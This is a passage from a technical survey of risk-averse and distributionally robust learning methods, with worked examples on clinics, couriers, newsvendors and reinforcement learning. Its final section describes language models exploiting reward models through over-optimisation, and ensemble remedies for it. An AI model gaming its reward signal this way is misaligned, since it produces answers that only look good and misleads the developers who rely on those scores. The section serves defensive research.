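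*Risk extrapolation*, from Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, also allows for shifts beyond such mixtures. Its minimax version lets the weights fall to some λ_min below zero. With m groups, the objective becomes

(1 − mλ_min) max_g R_g(θ) + λ_min Σ R_g(θ).

With two groups and λ_min = −0.5, the worst group has weight 1.5 and the other has weight −0.5. This corresponds to continuing the difference between the two groups half as far again. Krueger and colleagues also propose a simpler version that penalises variance:

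average training loss + κ Var(R_1(θ), …, R_m(θ)),

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. This resembles the mean-variance expansion of group-level tilting, though the variance is between groups and not between posterior draws.

To compare these methods, suppose a third model has the same minority loss as the even model, 0.3, but a lower majority loss of 0.2. The variance penalty uses κ = 50 and weights the two groups equally.

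| Objective | Uneven (0.9, 0.1) | Even (0.3, 0.3) | Third (0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training average | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Group-level tilting, β = 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Group DRO | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Minimax risk extrapolation, λ_min = −0.5 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Variance penalty, κ = 50 | 8.18 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Both versions of risk extrapolation rank the even model above the third, although the third is at least as good for every patient. This is the failure of monotonicity described earlier for mean-variance objectives.

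Krueger and colleagues deliberately accept higher training losses, and they illustrate why with coloured images of handwritten digits. In the training environments, colour predicts the label better than shape does, but the strength of this relationship varies, and in the test environment it is reversed. A model that relies on colour has different losses in different training environments, so a strong variance penalty pushes it towards shape, even though its training losses rise. No mixture of the training environments includes the reversal, and group DRO would favour a weaker penalty because that gives a lower worst-case training loss.

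A gap in loss between groups can be evidence that the model relies on something unstable, but it can also arise because one group is harder to predict. Krueger and colleagues warn that if one clinic's measurements are noisier than another's, risk extrapolation can make predictions equally bad at both. Group-level tilting and group DRO are monotone in each group's loss, so they are safer when future data will probably be a mixture of the known groups.

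In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) objected that the variance penalty lacked theoretical support. They changed it slightly and derived a way to tune its strength.

### Evidence from tests with a shift

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tested several methods for predicting which of 47,621 people earn more than $50,000 a year. One of the smallest groups, Black people who earn more than that, has only 555 members, about 1% of the dataset. The training data had equal numbers of people at each level of education, while the test data kept the original proportions.

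Empirical risk minimisation reached an average accuracy of 0.55 but only 0.08 in the worst group. Standard distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) also did very badly, and for both methods the best and worst groups differed by more than 0.9 in accuracy. A general ambiguity set therefore gave these groups little protection. In its developers' own comparison, the paper's method, which combines group robustness with uncertainty about the distribution within each group, outperformed all the baselines, including group DRO.

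*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for handling shifts between data sources, notes that large neural networks can reach zero training error in every group and still fail on the worst group in testing. In that case, a transform across groups has nothing to penalise, and neither does one across posterior draws. However, Krueger and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Sagawa and co-authors in which group DRO significantly improved performance on rare groups of bird images, even though the model classified every training image correctly.

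Optimising for the worst group can also be too pessimistic when there are many sources. *Quantile risk minimisation* instead minimises a chosen quantile of the losses across training environments, so that the model performs well with a chosen probability. Another variant also weights individual examples within each group, for cases where the known groups do not match the misleading patterns in the data.

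In both the income and coloured-digit experiments, the researchers constructed the shifts and knew which groups or environments mattered, which favours group methods. These experiments offer little guidance for cases where the learner has no group labels to use, such as when a hospital's patients change for an unrecorded reason.

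## Other rules that hedge over a posterior

Researchers in operations research also start from a posterior over distributions, but some of their rules guard against a different kind of error. Consider a newsvendor who must order stock before she knows demand, and who models demand as exponential. She may doubt her estimate of average demand, which is a parameter, and more data will remove that doubt. She may also doubt that demand is exponential. If her posterior contains only exponential distributions, more data cannot remove this doubt about the model family, because the posterior concentrates on the exponential distribution closest to the truth even when demand is not exponential.

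A Dirichlet process posterior covers distributions of every shape, so there is little reason to worry that the family is wrong. But many decision makers already have a parametric model, and Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, consider Bariletto and Ho's Dirichlet process methods poorly suited to such decision makers.

### Bayesian risk optimisation

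Zhou and Xie proposed *Bayesian risk optimisation* in 2015, and Wu, Zhu and Zhou analysed it in *A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization* (2016). The learner minimises

ρ_Q( R_p(θ) ),

where ρ_Q now stands for any rule that turns the posterior distribution of the expected loss into a single number. If ρ_Q is entropic risk, this is the exponential smooth criterion. Wu and colleagues study the mean, a mean-variance objective, CVaR and *value-at-risk* (VaR), which is a quantile. The 90% VaR is the smallest number that R_p(θ) stays at or below with posterior probability 0.9.

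VaR ignores how large the expected loss gets beyond the quantile. The earlier decision C, which has a 10% chance of an expected loss of 0.9, has a 90% VaR of only 0.4. Ignoring the tail can help if the tail is an artefact of a vague prior. Shapiro and Li (2026) show in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that a tiny probability of an enormous loss can change CVaR by any amount but barely changes VaR. However, VaR is not convex, so the training objective may have several minima even when every expected loss is convex in θ.

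*Solving Bayesian Risk Optimization via Nested Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2020) summarises a result of Wu and colleagues that, for large samples, these objectives are close to the posterior mean plus a multiple of the half-width of a confidence interval for the true expected loss. With VaR or CVaR, the premium therefore shrinks like 1/√n, more slowly than the smooth premium, which shrinks like 1/n when β is fixed. The table shows this difference for the shop's next-day promise, with 30% of recorded parcels late at every sample size.

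| Deliveries on record | Posterior mean | Smooth, β = 0.1 | 90% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.333 | 0.428 | 0.511 |
| 100 | 0.304 | 0.314 | 0.363 |
| 1,000 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.319 |

VaR gives a learner a margin proportional to her sampling error without any adjustment as data arrive. If the posterior is parametric, however, both rules hedge only against uncertainty about the parameters.

### Worst cases around each model

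Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2023), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, address doubt about the family. Their rule, Bayesian-DRO, minimises

∫ max{ R_P(θ) : KL(P‖p) ≤ ε } Q(dp).

For each candidate p, an opponent may pick any distribution P within a KL divergence of ε, whether or not P belongs to the family. The learner then averages the worst cases over the posterior. By the duality for a KL budget, the worst case around p is

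min over λ > 0 of { λε + λ log ∫ exp(h(θ, ξ)/λ) p(dξ) } ≈ R_p(θ) + √(2ε) · sd_p(h),

where sd_p(h) is the standard deviation of the individual loss under p, and the approximation holds for small ε. Shapiro and colleagues describe the resulting penalty as a posterior standard deviation, but it is the average of each model's own standard deviation. It measures how much the loss varies between data points, not how much the models disagree.

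This penalty remains as the posterior narrows. As data accumulate, the objective converges to the worst case around the family member closest to the truth. A fixed ε also gives some protection against distribution shift. In the clinic's case, raising the minority share from 10% to 50% corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.51, so a learner with ε = 0.51 would choose the even model however many patients she had. She would also guard against equally large changes in every other group.

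Bayesian-DRO even gives a slightly better score to a decision when the models disagree about it. For any fixed λ, the expression in braces is concave in p, because the logarithm is concave and the integral is linear in p. A minimum of concave functions is also concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average worst case is never higher than the worst case around the posterior predictive p̄.

Shapiro and colleagues tested the rule on a newsvendor who pays 8 for each unit of unmet demand and 3 for each unsold unit. Demand followed a normal distribution with mean 10 and variance 100, restricted to positive values, but the model was exponential. With unlimited data, plain averaging would settle on the exponential distribution with the right mean and order about 16.7 units, while the best order is 17.4. The table gives costs on the true distribution over 200 repetitions. The "small ball" around each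 model is just large enough to contain a distribution under which the sample's best order is optimal. The "large ball" has a radius equal to the estimated divergence between the data and the model.

| Method | Mean cost, 5 observations | Variance | Mean cost, 20 observations | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain posterior average | 35.8 | 1,119 | 32.2 | 833 |
| Sample average | 36.8 | 1,082 | 32.2 | 754 |
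| Bayesian-DRO, small ball | 36.2 | 824 | 33.2 | 601 |
| Bayesian-DRO, large ball | 43.1 | 802 | 38.6 | 479 |

With five observations, the small ball cut the variance by about a quarter compared with plain averaging and raised the mean cost by only 1%. The large ball was much too conservative. Bayesian-DRO did better than a standard robust method that used a Wasserstein ball around the sample when the assumed family was right, and worse when it was wrong.

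Shapiro and colleagues also mention a variant that puts the KL ball around the posterior itself. This gives the exponential smooth criterion with a limit on the KL divergence instead of a penalty, and it covers uncertainty about the parameters but not about the model family. A learner uncertain about both could apply φ to the worst-case expected loss for each parameter value before averaging over the posterior.

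### Worst cases over one set

Dellaporta and colleagues object that Bayesian-DRO does not correspond to any single worst-case distribution, and that it requires samples from the posterior and then from each sampled model. They use the posterior to build one ambiguity set and take an ordinary worst case over it. Their two versions are

{ P : KL(P‖p̄) ≤ ε } and { P : ∫ KL(P‖p) Q(dp) ≤ ε }.

The *predictive set* is a ball around the posterior predictive p̄. The worst case over this ball is the entropic risk of the individual loss with a budget, so it depends on the posterior only through p̄. This worst case can be infinite. For example, a normal model with unknown variance has a heavy-tailed predictive distribution, under which the exponential of a linear loss has no finite mean.

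The *expectation set* limits the average divergence from the candidates. For exponential families, a class that includes the normal, exponential and Bernoulli distributions, Dellaporta and colleagues prove that

∫ KL(P‖p) Q(dp) = KL(P‖p̂) + G.

Here p̂ is the family member at the posterior mean of the natural parameter. For a late rate, the natural parameter is the log-odds. G is zero if the posterior is certain and positive otherwise. The set is therefore a ball of radius ε − G around p̂, and is empty if ε is below G. For a given ε, a more uncertain learner gets a smaller ball.

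The two shops from the first section show how each rule handles disagreement. One is split evenly between a 10% and a 50% courier, and the other is certain of 30%. The scores are for the next-day promise, and every KL ball uses ε = 0.2.

| Rule | Two possible couriers | One known courier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Smooth, β = 0.5 | 0.339 | 0.300 |
| Bayesian risk optimisation, CVaR over the worst 80% | 0.350 | 0.300 |
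| Bayesian-DRO | 0.569 | 0.606 |
| Predictive set | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| Expectation set | 0.444 | 0.606 |

Only the smooth criterion and Bayesian risk optimisation make the uncertain shop more cautious than the other shop. The uncertain shop's score is so low under the expectation set because G is 0.112 and p̂ has a late rate of 25%. The comparison is a little unfair, since Dellaporta and colleagues recommend an ε large enough for the set to contain the true distribution. That ε is G plus the divergence of the truth from p̂, so it rises with the learner's uncertainty. It accounts for both estimation error and a wrong model family, but the learner has to estimate it from the same data.

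In their newsvendor experiments, the researchers gave each method 20 observations of demand and repeated this 500 times. They compared the methods by the mean and variance of the cost on new data, and varied the number of samples used to compute each objective.

- With five products and a correct normal model, both sets dominated Bayesian-DRO: for every setting of Bayesian-DRO, some setting of theirs had a lower mean and a lower variance.
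- With one product and a correct exponential model, they dominated it only for ε of 0.5 or more, and only with 25 or 100 samples.
- With one product and a normal model of truncated normal demand, the expectation set dominated both other methods at 25 and 100 samples, and all three performed similarly at 900.

*Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2024), an earlier version of the work, found the same pattern for one product with a correct normal model. Much of the advantage is therefore computational, because the sets need fewer samples to reach a good decision.

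A test on 28 stocks supports this reading. The expectation set and Bayesian-DRO gave similar trade-offs between mean and variance, but the expectation set took about 0.01 seconds to solve because its worst case has an exact formula. Bayesian-DRO took 3.4 or 4.5 seconds (the paper gives both figures). The predictive set did worse than both in mean and variance.

### Mixtures and averaged neighbourhoods

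*Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* (Ma, Chen and Chen, 2025) restricts the worst case to a parametric family. It treats the data distribution as a mixture of fixed components with unknown weights, such as asset returns under different market regimes. The learner decides how far the true weights might move, then uses the posterior to widen that range enough to allow for estimation error. The clinic could use its patient groups as components and allow each share to move by 0.4. Even with unlimited data, the uneven model's worst case would then be 0.50, and the clinic would choose the even model. Unlike a general KL ball, this range contains only changes in the mix of groups, so it doesn't protect against changes in the patients within a group.

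Righi and Targino (2026), in *Robust risk measures*, replace the worst case by an average over a neighbourhood. Their neighbourhoods are mostly balls of payoffs, although one example uses a Bayesian model of distributions. If X is a payoff and ρ a risk measure, their robust version is

∫ ρ(Z) μ(dZ),

where μ is a probability distribution over payoffs Z within distance r of X and gives more weight to the closer ones. For most common risk measures, the result varies continuously with r and returns to ρ(X) as r goes to zero. It also levels off as r grows, under mild conditions, whereas in their Bayesian example the worst case grew linearly. A larger ball does not always mean more caution. In one of their examples, the measured risk falls from 1 towards 0 as r increases.

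This kind of average adds no aversion by itself. If ρ is an expectation and every perturbation Z − X is as likely as its opposite, the perturbations cancel and the result is ρ(X). Any premium has to come from curvature in ρ, much as aversion in the smooth criterion comes from curvature in φ.

### Plans that the learner abandons

So far the learner has made one decision. Suppose the shop, with equal weight on the 10% and the 50% courier, sends a trial parcel before it decides what to promise on a large batch of orders. As in the first section, the weekly promise costs 0.3 per order and the next-day promise costs the late rate. With the exponential transform at β = 0.3, the shop compares plans as follows:

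| Plan | Expected loss, 10% courier | Expected loss, 50% courier | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-day if the trial is on time, weekly if it is late | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.292 |
| Always weekly | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| Always next-day | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.362 |

The shop adopts the plan that depends on the trial. If the parcel arrives on time, the probability that the courier is the better one rises from 0.50 to 0.64. But the certainty equivalent of the next-day promise is now 0.308, so the shop switches to the weekly promise, whose loss is 0.300. It would also promise weekly delivery after a late parcel, so it always does so, even though it initially preferred the plan that depends on the trial.

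The original plan looked good because half of all trials with the 50% courier would be late, and the shop would then avoid the next-day promise. This lowered the expected loss under that courier from 0.50 to 0.40. Once the trial parcel has arrived on time, the plan no longer protects the shop in this way. The reversal in the earlier urn example happens for the same reason. The smooth criterion averages over the trial's outcomes within each model before it applies φ, so the best choice after one outcome depends on what the shop would have done after the other. A plain average avoids the reversal because it is a sum of separate contributions from each outcome.

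Shapiro and Li call a policy *time consistent* if it is optimal at the start and remains optimal at every later stage, given what has happened. A recursive formulation achieves this by working backwards:

1. For each outcome of the trial, update the posterior and find the promise with the lowest certainty equivalent.
2. Treat that certainty equivalent as the loss that follows the outcome.
3. Under each courier, average these losses over the outcomes of the trial, then take the certainty equivalent over the original posterior.

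In the example, the best value after either outcome is 0.300, so the recursive value is 0.300 and the shop expects from the start to promise weekly delivery. It no longer makes plans that it will later abandon, but it gives up a plan with a value of 0.292 under the original criterion. If the shop can bind itself to that plan, for instance by programming the response in advance, it does not need the recursion.

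For many risk measures, the learner cannot have both properties. A coherent risk measure is monotone, doubles when the loss doubles, rises by c when the loss rises by c, and never gives the sum of two losses a higher risk than the sum of their separate risks. Shapiro and Li recall that among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of the total loss, only the expectation and the maximum break down into steps of the same kind. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that the value of a nested measure can depend on the order in which rewards arrive, which makes it harder to interpret.

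### Reinforcement learning with nested risk measures

A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of repeated decisions. In each state the agent picks an action, pays a cost and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. Here the unknown distribution p consists of these transition probabilities. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) extended Bayesian risk optimisation to this setting. In the infinite-horizon version that *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses, the value V of a state s satisfies

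V(s) = min over actions of ρ_Q( E_p[ cost + g V(next state) ] ),

where the discount factor g, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later costs.

The equation applies the same posterior at every step, as if new transition probabilities were drawn each time. This can understate the risk from an unknown that stays the same across steps. Suppose the shop makes the next-day promise on two batches with the same courier and learns nothing in between. At β = 0.3, the premium on the total loss is 0.212, but applying the criterion once per batch gives 0.124. With CVaR the two calculations agree here, because doubling the loss doubles CVaR.

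New data also change the posterior, which changes the value function and the best policy. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) notes this for a version based on quantiles. The recursion is therefore time consistent for a fixed posterior, but an agent that keeps learning may still revise its plans. To avoid this, the agent would have to include its posterior in the state and anticipate every update, as the shop did with its trial parcel.

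*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) applies a single coherent risk measure to the posterior distribution of a policy's whole loss, instead of nesting risk measures. This form is closer to the smooth criterion, and it suits an agent that trains once and then follows a fixed policy.

*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) nests two risk measures at each step. The inner one applies to random costs and states under given transition probabilities, and the outer one applies to the posterior over those probabilities. Han, He and Liu motivate this with a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but does not know the income distribution. If she pools both kinds of uncertainty, she calculates the average income of the bottom 5% of her predictive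 distribution. If she keeps them apart, she calculates that average under each candidate distribution, then averages the results over the worst half of the candidates.

Their algorithm alternates between updating the posterior and recalculating the value function. Han and colleagues prove that it converges to a near-optimal policy in the training environment, and they report benefits for both kinds of risk in two small experiments and an option-hedging task. Both measures must be coherent, which excludes the exponential transform. The outer measure has less effect as the posterior converges to the training environment's transition probabilities, so long training removes most of the protection that the paper says it provides against differences between training and deployment.

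### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, a network that learns from human judgements to score answers. If they optimise too hard against it, the language model finds answers that score well without being good, which is called *over-optimisation*. Coste and co-authors tested a remedy in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They trained several reward models and combined their scores R₁, …, R_k for each answer in one of three ways:

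- the mean score
- the lowest score
- the mean score minus λ times the variance of the scores

The mean is not conservative, because one model that greatly overrates an answer can raise the answer's average score. Using the lowest score prevents this as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. In the paper, the ensembles helped reduce over-optimisation.

The variance rule resembles the mean-variance expansion of the smooth criterion, with rewards in place of losses, and taking the lowest score resembles the criterion's worst-case limit. But like other mean-variance objectives, the variance rule is not monotone, so raising one reward model's score can lower the combined score. With λ = 2, an answer that two reward models score at 1 and 3 gets a combined score of 0, while an answer that both score at 1 gets 1. The exponential certainty equivalent with a matching β of 0.25 gives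 the first answer 1.17 and the second 1.

The rules also differ in where they measure disagreement. The smooth criterion would average each reward model's scores over all prompts and then compare the averages, whereas the ensemble rules compare the models' scores for each answer. Suppose one model scores the answers to two prompts at 1 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 1. Both averages are 0.5, so the smooth criterion adds no penalty, but the lowest-score rule gives both answers 0. The smooth criterion assumes that one candidate is right about everything, which is implausible for reward models because each may be wrong about different prompts. Comparing scores answer by answer is therefore probably better here.

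Ensembles of large reward models need extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore proposes an estimate of uncertainty that needs less of both and that developers can add to a trained reward model. No rule based on disagreement helps if every reward model scores the same answers too highly, which can happen when they are all trained on the same flawed human judgements.
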